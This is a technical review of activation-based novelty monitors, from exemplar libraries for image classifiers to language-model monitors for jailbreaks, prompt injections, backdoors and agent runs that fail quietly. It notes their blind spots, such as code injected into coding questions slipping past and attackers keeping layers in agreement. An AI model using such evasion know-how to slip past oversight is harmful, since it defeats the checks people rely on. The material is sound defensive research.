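Patterns and boxes take much less memory than storing every activation, but a small library of real-valued activations takes even less. On ImageNet, keeping 1% of the activations hardly affected the *k*-th neighbour score, so saving memory isn't a strong reason to use patterns or boxes unless the library needs many exemplars. Speed is a better reason to use boxes, and few methods are faster or use less memory than storing a single range per neuron.

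The methods also discard different information. On-off patterns record which neurons fire together but not how strongly, so (0.01, 0, 0.01, 0) and (500, 0, 500, 0) are stored as the same pattern. Ranges would catch the 500, but they don't record which values occur together or any gaps between the smallest and largest values. Exemplars preserve both strengths and combinations to within the novelty threshold, unless the program rescales the activations, which discards their overall length.

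Mistakes in the reference data are also harder to undo with ranges than with stored exemplars. An engineer can trace a bad exemplar to the corrupted image that produced it and delete the exemplar. A range doesn't record which image widened it, so the engineer has to rebuild it from the training data.

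## Libraries that predict a classifier's answers

Most detectors use stored activations to judge whether an input looks familiar, but Lee built the library networks of 2019 and 2020 mainly to predict the classifier's answer. Lee reasoned that if a program can predict the answer from patterns stored in a hidden layer, those patterns must contain the information behind the decision.

Lee expected real classes to form several clusters of activations each, so the program also has to learn which answers go with which exemplars. If every class formed one tight cluster, a digit library would store ten exemplars, and the nearest one would determine the answer.

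### Linking exemplars to answers

After building a library from the training images with a minimum similarity of θ, the program runs the images through the network again and calculates a link between each exemplar and each possible answer:

*W* = Σ ± exp(−(1 − *s*) / 0.01).

The sum covers all the training images, and *s* is the cosine similarity between an image's activation and the exemplar. The sign is plus if the network gave that answer and minus otherwise. Lee used the network's own answers instead of the correct labels because the aim was to predict what the network does, including its mistakes.

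The exponential falls steeply as similarity decreases. An image with a similarity of 1 contributes 1 to the link, one at 0.99 contributes 0.37, and one at 0.95 contributes only 0.007. When θ is 0.65, an image with a similarity of 0.8 can be too similar to store but adds only about two billionths to the link. An exemplar's links therefore depend on the classifier's answers for its own image and for others that are nearly identical.

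Suppose exemplar A comes from an image that the network called a 4. The network also called a second image, with a similarity to A of 0.99, a 4, and it called a third, with a similarity of 0.98, a 9. The three images contribute 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so A's link to 4 is 1 + 0.37 − 0.14 = 1.23. Its link to 9 is −1.23, and its link to 7, which the network didn't answer for any of the three images, is −1.50.

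### A vote with three exemplars

For a new image, the program finds the most similar exemplars, multiplies each exemplar's links by its similarity to the new activation, and adds the results for each answer. It predicts that the classifier will give the answer with the highest total. Lee used three exemplars for the digit classifier and eight for the photograph network.

In this example, exemplars B and C each come from an image the network called a 9, and neither has any near-duplicates.

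| Exemplar | Similarity to new image | Link to 4 | Link to 7 | Link to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.23 | −1.50 | −1.23 |
| B | 0.90 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The total for 4 is 0.95 × 1.23 − 0.90 − 0.80, or about −0.53. The total for 9 is 0.53 and the total for 7 is about −3.1, so the library predicts a 9, even though the nearest exemplar is a 4.

Links add up over training images, so an exemplar in a crowded area has more influence. If the training set contained three more images that the network called a 4, each with a similarity of 0.99 to A, A's link to 4 would rise to 2.34. The total for 4 would become 0.52 and the total for 9 would become −0.52, reversing the prediction.

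### Predicting a digit classifier's answers

Lee's digit classifier had two convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine information from all positions. Earlier layers generally had larger libraries, but Lee also gives the first fully connected layer as an example of the largest.

On test images, the libraries predicted the network's answers reliably, and accuracy rose with θ. A higher θ gives more exemplars, so the three that vote tend to be closer to the new activation. Later layers gave better predictions than earlier ones. Accuracy was much higher when Lee counted a prediction as correct if the network's answer was among the library's top three, but this is a much easier test, since three random guesses out of ten digits would succeed 30% of the time.

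Predicting the classifier's answer from the last fully connected layer is nearly trivial, because that layer produces the digit scores. The earlier layers are a better test of whether hidden activity encodes that answer.

Even there, the test can't show whether the library predicts the network's answer or just identifies the digit in the image. If a network classifies 99% of test digits correctly, a library that always identified the true digit would match 99% of the network's answers without predicting any of its mistakes. Comparing raw pixels with stored digits, without any network, also identifies well over 90% of MNIST test digits. The images the network gets wrong would provide a better test, but Lee doesn't report accuracy on them separately. Lee acknowledges that these correlations may not fully explain how a network works.

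### Which digits each layer confuses

Lee also measured how close each library came to choosing another digit. For each image, the program raises *e* to the power of the other digit's total and divides by *e* to the power of the correct digit's total. It then averages these ratios over images of the same digit. If an image of a 4 gets a total of 2 for 4 and −3 for 9, the ratio is *e*^−5, or about 0.007.

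In both convolutional layers, nines were relatively easy to confuse with other digits. This confusion was lower in the first fully connected layer and extremely low in the last. Fours looked relatively similar to nines in every layer. The pattern was about the same at θ = 0.65 and θ = 0.75. Lee's explanation is that nines share many local features with other digits, so a layer that processes small patches distinguishes them poorly, while a fully connected layer can use the positions of those features.

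These are small differences between mostly confident predictions. Lee's charts of the ratio go up to only 0.014 at the lower θ and 0.007 at the higher one. The charts also leave out the clearest confusions, because the average includes only images for which the library chose the correct digit.

The improvement in later layers could partly come from the formula. Links grow when more training images have nearly identical activations, and Lee found that activations were more alike in later layers. Because the formula uses an exponential, making all the links five times as large would reduce a ratio of 0.01 to one ten-billionth, even if the same exemplars voted for the same digits.

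Lee suggests two ways to use such results to repair networks, but didn't test either. An engineer could add filters to a convolutional layer that can't separate two classes, or retrain a fully connected layer alone if it performs badly.

### Predicting a photograph classifier's answers

The second network was ResNet44, the 44-layer photograph classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Lee built five libraries, one each for the first convolutional layer, three blocks of layers and the final fully connected layer.

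The libraries predicted this network's answers less accurately than the digit classifier's, but Lee still describes the predictions as reliable. Activations were most similar in the first block. Lee proposes that this block makes the detected features more uniform and that later blocks sort them into classes.

### Agreement between layers

Each library makes its own prediction, and Lee noticed that the predictions from different layers usually agreed. Lee supposed that training produces this agreement and that it might not hold for inputs unlike the training data.

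To measure agreement, the program takes votes from the 20 most similar exemplars in each library. It then applies the softmax to each library's totals, calculates the cosine similarity between the resulting probabilities for every pair of layers, and averages the similarities.

For example, suppose there are three layers and three possible answers.

| Layer | Probability of 4 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 9 |
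|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first and second layers have a similarity of 0.995, but the third has a similarity of only 0.18 to the first and 0.26 to the second. The average of the three similarities is 0.48. If the third layer had the same probabilities as the second, the average would be 0.997.

Lee tested this on 200 normal and 200 adversarially altered images from each dataset. The attack changed each image in 40 small steps to push the network towards a wrong answer, and kept the change to each pixel within a limit. Lee varied this limit and tried seven sets of values for θ.

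In the example Lee shows for digits, the agreement scores of normal and altered images are clearly separated. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was generally above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets of scores still overlap heavily, and with only 200 images of each kind, chance alone could shift the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction.

Lee didn't compare agreement with simpler scores, such as the distance to the nearest exemplar in the same libraries. That comparison would have shown whether the links and votes improve detection. The attack also targeted only the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the libraries could look for changes that fool the network while keeping the layers in agreement.

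### Why agreement may not detect new sources

Lee proposed using low agreement to detect inputs from new sources, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, and then getting a second opinion from a person or another network. The experiments included no such inputs, and success on altered images is weak evidence that the method would work on inputs from new sources.

An altered 4 still looks like a 4, so the early layers may favour 4 while the later ones favour the wrong answer. But the letter O looks like a zero, so every library might agree on zero.

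An input that resembles nothing in the libraries could get the highest possible agreement. If its activations were at right angles to every exemplar in every layer, all the totals would be zero. The softmax would then give each digit a probability of 10% in every layer, and the agreement would be 1. A monitor that also checked the similarity to the nearest exemplar would easily catch this input.

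Later researchers tested hidden layers on inputs from new sources. *p-DkNN* (2022) applied statistical tests to the internal layers of a trained classifier and outperformed other recent methods on artificial and standard datasets. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attached separate detectors to successive layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last two detectors detected most of the unfamiliar images from two complex collections, while the first seven detected most of those from three simpler ones. Early detectors responded more to colours and textures, and late ones to objects and scenes.

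These results support monitoring several layers, but not necessarily measuring whether the layers agree. An image with a strange texture might be far from every exemplar in an early layer without changing that layer's vote. A separate distance score for each layer would still show that the image is unusual.

### Replacing exemplars with a self-organising map

Lee and Vijayan later replaced the growing library with a self-organising map in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (2023). This map is a fixed grid of units that each store one vector. For each training activation, the program finds the unit with the most similar vector and moves that vector towards the activation. It also moves the vectors of neighbouring units, but by less, so nearby units end up with similar vectors. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) explains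 that such a map both groups the data and reduces it to fewer dimensions. That paper uses maps built from activations to find where a network represents particular concepts.

A map has a known size from the start, but it lacks the library's coverage guarantee, and its vectors may not match any real activation.

Lee and Vijayan studied the ImageNet classifiers ResNet18, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19. They summarised each channel's activity by its maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass, which gave 256 numbers for the first block of ResNet18. They trained a separate map for each of four blocks on 50,000 training images and tested the maps on 50,000 validation images. Most of the results come from maps with 400 units. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so some classes had to share units. Maps with 100 to 1,600 units gave similar results.

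Images of the same class tended to activate nearby units, and these groups were tighter in deeper blocks. The same was true of the validation images, so the maps generalized beyond their training images.

Activations varied more in the deep blocks than in the early ones, the reverse of Lee's result for the digit classifier. The two results came from different networks and different ways of summarising activations, so neither supports a general rule about which layers need the largest libraries.

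Lee and Vijayan also found that images the ResNets misclassified lay farther from the centre of their true class on the map. This doesn't immediately provide an error detector, because a monitor doesn't have access to the true class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the image may be far from the cat centre but close to the dog centre, and a monitor that checked only the distance to the predicted class's centre would accept it.

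They then measured how far adversarial changes moved images on the map, using 500 pairs of normal and altered images. As the changes became stronger, the distance grew rapidly in the first two blocks but much more slowly in the last two. When the limit on pixel changes rose from 0.01 to 0.04, the increase in distance was statistically significant in the first two blocks but not in the last. Lee and Vijayan conclude that the early blocks respond to the strength of the change and the late blocks more to its pattern. Another possibility is that the weakest attack had already moved the late activations to a different class, so stronger attacks moved them little further.

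A working monitor would receive the altered image without its normal counterpart, so it couldn't measure this distance. Lee and Vijayan suggested that it could instead record which unit responds in each block and look for unusual sequences. For example, an image might activate a unit typical of cats in one block and a unit typical of trucks in the next. They expected this to work on altered images and speculated that it might also work on inputs from new sources, but they left building and testing one to future work.

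## Libraries of language model activations

Results from image classifiers may not apply to language models, because a language model has no fixed list of classes and produces an activation for every token. Rumbelow has tested what libraries of these activations capture. Other researchers have built monitors that compare a model's activations with those from normal use, but most of these store averages instead of exemplars.

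### Ordinary text, Bulgarian and random tokens

In May 2026, Rumbelow measured how far activations from three sources lie from the nearest exemplar: ordinary text from the Pile, articles from Bulgarian Wikipedia, and tokens picked at random. The libraries came from running the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the Pile. The Pile contains little Bulgarian, and random tokens don't form a text.

At layer 20, the random tokens were on average 0.04 to 0.08 farther in cosine distance from the nearest exemplar than ordinary text was. The gap was wider in finer libraries and narrower in later layers. At one threshold, it was 0.088 at layer 4 and 0.049 at layer 20, perhaps because later layers make the activations of very different inputs more similar. Bulgarian mostly fell between ordinary text and random tokens, but in the layer-20 library with a 4th-percentile threshold, it was slightly nearer to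 the exemplars than ordinary text was.

These gaps are small. An increase in cosine distance from 0.70 to 0.75, for example, changes the angle from about 73 degrees to about 76. Even the random tokens were, on average, within the novelty threshold of an exemplar, so a monitor that used this threshold as its alarm level would accept a typical random token. The activations from random tokens also have something in common with those from real text, since a vector pointing in a random direction would typically be about 0.93 from the nearest of several hundred exemplars, well beyond the 4th-percentile threshold of 0.86.

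The detection rate depends on both the gap between the average scores and how much individual scores vary. Suppose the scores for ordinary and random tokens follow bell curves with the same standard deviation and averages 0.05 apart.

| Standard deviation | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 87% |

A detector with the same gap could therefore be good or nearly useless. Averaging the scores over a whole text would help. If token scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 and a text had 128 independent tokens, the text's average score would have a standard deviation of only 0.009, and the AUROC would be almost 1. But tokens in the same text are related, and if the scores of any two had a correlation of 0.2, the AUROC for whole texts would be only about 0.78.

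Random tokens are also easy to detect without a library, because the model would give nearly every token a very low probability. Bulgarian text is closer to what a deployed model might receive, and its distances were less consistent. A later version of Rumbelow's paper omits this test.

### Using a region to detect a concept

The later version tests whether regions correspond to recognisable concepts and compares these regions with sparse autoencoders. These networks rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, and researchers treat each direction as a possible feature of the text.

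Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as biographical information or references to debugging tools. Each concept comes with 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half of each set contain the concept. Her program did the following for each concept:

1. It scored every training text against every region, using the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any token in the text.
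2. It calculated how well each region's scores separated the texts with the concept from those without it, and kept the best region.
3. It scored the test texts with that region alone.

The table gives the average AUROC on the test texts, all for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The scores for the other methods come from AxBench's published results.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Small trained intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
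| Direction fitted to the labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Best of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | 0.931 |
| Prompting a language model with the concept | 0.921 |
| Best of about 16,000 autoencoder features | 0.911 |
| Autoencoder feature assigned by the benchmark | 0.755 |

The regions beat the autoencoder features under the same selection rule, although there were fewer regions to choose from. This is a good result for such a simple method, especially since AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. But the library scored only 0.006 higher than the classifier that uses only the words. Much of the benchmark therefore seems to test vocabulary, and it is a weak test of concepts that a text expresses without typical words.

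More regions did not always help. A library with 18,674 regions scored 0.930, slightly less than the one with 5,796. A library with only 226 regions still scored 0.889.

Regions and autoencoder features mostly pick out different tokens. For layer 12 of the original Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow took up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region and each feature, then looked for pairs of a region and a feature that shared more than half of these tokens. In the library of 203 regions, about 20% had such a match. In the library of 20,295, about 11% did, and these matches covered only 6.7% of the autoencoder's features. She cautions that a low match rate in this test doesn't prove that either method has missed a concept.

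All these tests started with a known concept and labelled examples of it, which a novelty monitor doesn't have. Still, the results suggest that regions could help a person interpret an alarm, because the nearest region often has a recognisable subject.

### Regions that hold only harmful prompts

Rumbelow also built libraries from 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 benign ones, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. She did this for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The program that built the libraries had no access to the labels. She then counted how many harmful prompts fell in regions with no benign prompts.

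Before tuning, between 2% and 23% of the harmful prompts fell in such regions in Gemma, depending on the layer, and between 23% and 53% did in layers 10 to 14 of Llama. After tuning, the figure was 99% at Gemma's best layer and 100% at Llama's. The two libraries were almost the same size, but Gemma's grouped the harmful prompts into 37 regions and Llama's into 91.

The harmful and benign prompts came from different collections, so differences in wording might have been enough to separate them. To test this, Rumbelow clustered the prompts by their words and two-word phrases, using 161 clusters to match the size of Llama's library. Only 27% of the harmful prompts fell in clusters that contained only harmful prompts, so vocabulary alone can't explain the result. However, all these figures describe the prompts used to build the libraries, and a monitor would need to separate new prompts equally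 well.

The separation held even when the models failed to refuse. Llama complied with 78 of the harmful prompts, 75 of which were in purely harmful regions. Gemma complied with 34, of which 32 were in such regions. A monitor might therefore catch some requests that the model wrongly answers, but only if it uses the regions' labels. The distance to the nearest exemplar would flag none of these prompts, because each one is either in the library or within the novelty threshold of a prompt that is.

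### Regions that appear after fine-tuning

A library can also detect a change in the model when the inputs stay the same. Rumbelow tested this on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game. Each version gives clues about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but avoids saying it.

She ran each version of the model on 500 transcripts of the game and built a library from its activations at layer 32. She used only the two fixed formatting tokens just before each of the model's replies, so the sampled tokens never contained the secret word. She then ran the original model on the same transcripts and listed the regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original.

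To interpret a region, she compared its mean with the vector that represents each token in the model's vocabulary, and ranked the tokens by cosine similarity. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one of the new regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those versions the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians", so 19 versions had a recognisable clue. The other two secrets, "rock" and "salt", did not show up in any of the seven layers she checked.

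Chance can't explain this result, because random rankings would put the secret in some region's top four tokens less than 0.2% of the time. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and each library had at most 121 regions.

Finding the right region without knowing the secret is harder. Rumbelow chose the region to report for each version after looking for the secret word in the list. When she looked only at the two regions that had gained the most activations from the trained version, the word was in the top four tokens for 13 of the 21 versions. The region for "cloud" had five members, while the one for "flame" had 335. In a separate test, another model tried to guess the secret with the help of tokens from the top-ranked region. The tokens improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag".

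The secret's rank also depended on the layer. For "gold", the secret ranked first at layers 32 and 36 and second at layer 28, but it was more than 8,000 places down the list at layer 24 and more than 89,000 places down at layer 40.

The method also needs the original model for comparison and inputs that bring out the new behaviour. If a company released only the trained version, or the transcripts covered only unrelated topics such as cooking, the new regions might never appear.

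### Measuring how far a prompt is from normal ones

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes a way to reject strange requests. Anthropic's researchers computed one mean and one covariance matrix from the model's activations on a large collection of requests for ordinary help. They then scored each new activation by its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

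The program needs no examples of harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on which kinds of harm somebody thought to collect. The same approach could restrict a coding assistant to coding. But helpful requests vary enormously, and a single mean that has to represent recipes, poems and tax questions may fall between them.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, used a similar distance but measured how the activation changes from one layer to the next. Their monitor runs before the model writes anything. For the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's to get a change δ. It then compares δ with the changes on 200 normal prompts:

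*s* = |(δ − μ) / σ|.

Here μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Like any Mahalanobis distance, the score is most sensitive to deviations in numbers that normally vary little.

The monitor calculates *s* for every layer, puts these scores on a common scale and combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for scores that tend to vary together. If the combined score is higher than the scores of about 90% of the normal prompts, the model returns a safe standard message instead of an answer.

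Min and colleagues tested this on four models with three kinds of attack: backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email.

| Input | Share flagged |
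|---|---|
| Jailbreak, role-play template | 92–100% |
| Jailbreak, computer-optimised suffix | 65.5–99% |
| Jailbreak, softer role-play | 62–100% |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27–92% |
| Text instruction injected into an email or a coding question | 100% |
| Code injected into an email | 100% |
| Code injected into a coding question | 43–100% |

The two rows for injected code show the limits of this approach. The monitor caught all the code injected into emails, where code looks out of place, but on Llama-3-8B it missed more than half of the code injected into coding questions, where code looks normal.

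Min and colleagues trained 56 backdoored models with different triggers. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered prompts got past the monitor, depending on the type of model. These averages exclude two models that also misbehaved on normal prompts, for which about 77% of triggered prompts got past. Including them raises the highest average to 9.4%. The exclusion matters in practice because a monitor calibrated on a model that already misbehaves will treat misbehaviour as normal.

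In the backdoor tests, the average false alarm rate for each type of model was between 12.5% and 15.7% of normal prompts, above the target of 10%. This may be because each calibration prompt was included in the means and standard deviations used to score it, which makes calibration scores slightly too low. At a false alarm rate of 15%, about one normal user in seven would get the standard message instead of an answer. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the monitor caught every attack, only about one alarm in 151 would be genuine.

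A detector trained on labelled examples of each attack separated jailbreaks from normal prompts better than the monitor on most of the models. Its average lead in AUROC shrank from 0.16 on Llama-3-8B to 0.03 on the largest model. Its overhead per prompt was also at least 65 times as large, whereas the monitor added less than 0.1% to the model's running time. A fast monitor that needs no examples of attacks may still be useful as a first filter, with a slower check for the prompts it flags.

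### Isolation relative to the nearest neighbours

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) detected prompt injections with the local outlier factor, which keeps individual examples. This score compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its neighbours are. For example, if the stored points in one cluster are about 0.1 apart and those in another are about 1 apart, a new point 0.5 from its neighbours scores roughly 5 near the first cluster, because it is five times as isolated as they are, and about 1, which is normal, in the second. A plain nearest-neighbour distance would give both points the same score of 0.5.

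Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses, which convert a hidden activation into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer at that layer. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They stored these records, rather than raw activations, for half of the clean questions, then scored the other half with and without an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. Each score used the 20 nearest stored records.

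The tests used ten sets of questions, including five on which an earlier study had reported near-perfect detection. The simplest lens, the logit lens, reuses the model's own output step and so needs no training, which makes it a natural baseline. The table gives the average AUROC. The figures for the other five sets are derived from the published averages.

| Model | Trained lens, five easy sets | Logit lens, five easy sets | Trained lens, other five | Logit lens, other five |
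|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.789 | 0.845 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.781 | 0.725 |

Detection was almost perfect with either lens on the easy sets. It was much weaker on the other sets, which mostly test science knowledge and reasoning, and there the trained lens did better only for the largest model. Training the lens therefore did not consistently improve detection.

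The attack in this test switched the model's answer to the planted one on a median of 93% of questions per set in the 8-billion-parameter model and 100% in the largest model. The detector's input included the answer probabilities, so these switches gave it a strong signal. An injection that changed the model's behaviour without changing its answer would produce a weaker one. The comparison also can't show whether the detector would ignore a harmless extra sentence, because every altered question contained an attack.

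### Agent runs that quietly fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a booking system. It can fail without a visible error, for example by giving up early and writing a polite closing message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried to detect such failures by comparing each run with trusted successful runs.

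Their program records one activation per step, at the last token before the agent acts. From the trusted runs, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in the activation. The score for a step with activation *h* is

*z* = |(*h* − μ) / σ| / √*d*,

where *d* is the number of entries in the activation. Dividing by √*d* makes a typical score about 1 whatever the size of the model. The score for the whole run is the highest score of any step.

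The main test used simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. When the program scored a successful run, it left that run out of the reference. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of simpler signals.

| Score | Both | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from trusted activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
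| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance from trusted text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Another language model's verdict | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations gave the best results overall, but for the airline they barely beat counting the steps. Part of their success may come from transcript length, because the score is a maximum and a longer run has more chances to produce a high one. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679.

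Many of the failed runs ended with the agent handing the task to a person, which might be easy to spot. But a search for typical handover phrases reached an AUROC of only 0.594, so the wording of the handover doesn't explain the result. Failures without any tool error were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720) on 73 such failures and 62 successes.

The method also worked on school mathematics problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B and 852 trusted runs, the AUROC was 0.733 for activations and 0.579 for text. With Mistral-Small-24B, however, text did slightly better, at 0.67 compared with 0.63 for activations.

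The monitor's alarms are also less reliable when failures are rare. At a false alarm rate of 10%, 25% of the alarms are genuine if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are if 1% fail. Both figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first. They also found that each type of agent needs its own reference runs, so replacing the model means calibrating again.

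### What each program stores

The memory figures below assume that each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, except for Rumbelow's library, where it has 2,304.

| Work | What the program stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow | 5,796 exemplars | 13.4 million |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | One mean and one covariance matrix | 8.4 million |
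| Min and colleagues | A mean and standard deviation for each number in each of 32 layer changes, and a small matrix for combining layers | 263,000 |
| Naagarajan and Streif | One mean and one standard deviation for each number | 8,192 |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues | Answer probabilities for every clean reference question | Depends on the number of questions |

Only Rumbelow's program chooses its examples with a novelty threshold. Pettyjohn and colleagues keep every clean example in the reference half, up to 500 per set of questions, and the other three keep only summaries. The detection rates for prompts and agents therefore come from different methods, and none of them measures how well the distance to the nearest exemplar would work on the same inputs.

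Summaries suit reference sets as small as 200 prompts or 64 runs, because sets that small don't have an exemplar near every normal input. But only a program that stores exemplars can show a person the stored text closest to a flagged input.

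## Does a distant activation mean an unfamiliar input?

A monitor measures distances between activations, but the person who reads its alarms wants to know about the input. Getting from a large distance to a useful warning takes four premises:

1. Unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar activations.
2. The chosen distance reflects the differences that matter.
3. The library covers normal use.
4. Novelty is what the monitor should find.

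Each one fails in some realistic cases, and the remedies differ.

### When a network discards what is new

The toy layer with three neurons turned the image (1, 3, 2) into the activation (0, 0, 2). It also turns the very different image (0, 9, 2) into (0, 0, 2), because the ReLU replaces both negative sums with zero, so no distance computed from this layer can distinguish the two images.

A network can give an unfamiliar input nearly the same activations as its training data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their illustration, a network learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane. It mapped the whole plane onto a single line, so a point far from both clusters ended up in the same place as the training data.

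Ordinary training encourages collapse because it rewards a classifier only for separating the classes in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images from those classes correctly, but its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Its activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

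Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the information needed to tell familiar from unfamiliar images is missing from the last hidden layer. They trained a linear classifier on activations from both kinds of image, which no real monitor could do, and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. Even for the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on unfamiliar classes chosen to be hard. Some of this error could be avoidable, though, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary. It couldn't separate a ring of activations from the empty centre, which is easy to do with a library.

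Narrow training data make collapse worse. If every training image is a satellite photograph, knowing that an image is one doesn't help to predict its class, so a network that keeps only the information it needs for prediction will discard this. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a network that compresses its input as far as the task allows, which real networks may not do. The paper also tests DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a wide variety of pictures, before and after fine-tuning on narrow collections such as satellite images, tissue slides and playing cards. The table gives the AUROC of the *k*-th neighbour score, averaged over ten collections.

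| Source of the activations | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| Same network after fine-tuning | 0.910 | 0.758 |
| Both networks, in two stages | 0.990 | 0.739 |

Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes, such as a forest when it had learned only about residential and industrial areas. But it made handwritten digits harder to distinguish from satellite photographs. The two-stage system first uses the pretrained network to check whether the image comes from the right domain, then uses the fine-tuned one to look for new classes. It keeps most of both advantages but requires running two networks.

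*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an extreme form of this process, in which the activations of each class converge towards a single point. It also cites evidence that networks near this state are worse at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

A network may also have no feature that responds to what is new. For example, a photograph of a normal circuit board with an unknown insect on it contains every familiar feature of a circuit board. If the network has no feature for the insect, the activation stays close to that of a normal board. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors based only on familiar features consistently miss such anomalies.

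### Using other layers

Layers closer to the input may still contain information that later layers discard. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found early layers promising for detecting covariate shift, which fits the earlier evidence that these layers respond more to colours and textures.

However, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared the layers of several kinds of image network and found that switching from the last layer to a single earlier one rarely helped. For some networks, averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers worked better than using the last layer alone. With one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, this lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.3% to 30.7%. The FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures, but rose from 37.4%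 to 45.6% on one collection of scenes.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the combination of layers whose scores on normal images were the most concentrated, so they didn't need any unfamiliar examples. The best layers differed between datasets, so an engineer would have to repeat the search for each application. They also used each layer's confidence rather than the distance between its activations and stored ones, so the gains might not carry over to a library.

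In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the network's last step suppress features that could have distinguished known classes from unknown ones. To recover this information, their score combines the features from before and after the suppression. It outperformed earlier methods on several types of network.

### Training a network to preserve distances

The more direct remedy is to train the network so that different inputs can't end up with nearly the same activation. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, the requirement is

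*a* × |*x* − *y*| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *b* × |*x* − *y*|

for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*, with fixed positive numbers *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.5, two images that are 10 apart must have activations at least 5 apart, which rules out collapse. The upper limit stops tiny changes to the input from moving the activation a long way.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. The constraint raised the AUROC from 0.498 to 0.959 for one classifier and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

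Engineers can enforce the constraint in several ways. A penalty during training is easy to add, but it slows training, and its success depends on how strongly the engineer weights it. Limiting the size of each layer's weights is faster, but the network also needs connections that carry each layer's input forward. Reversible layers can guarantee the constraint, but they use much more memory and can be difficult to train.

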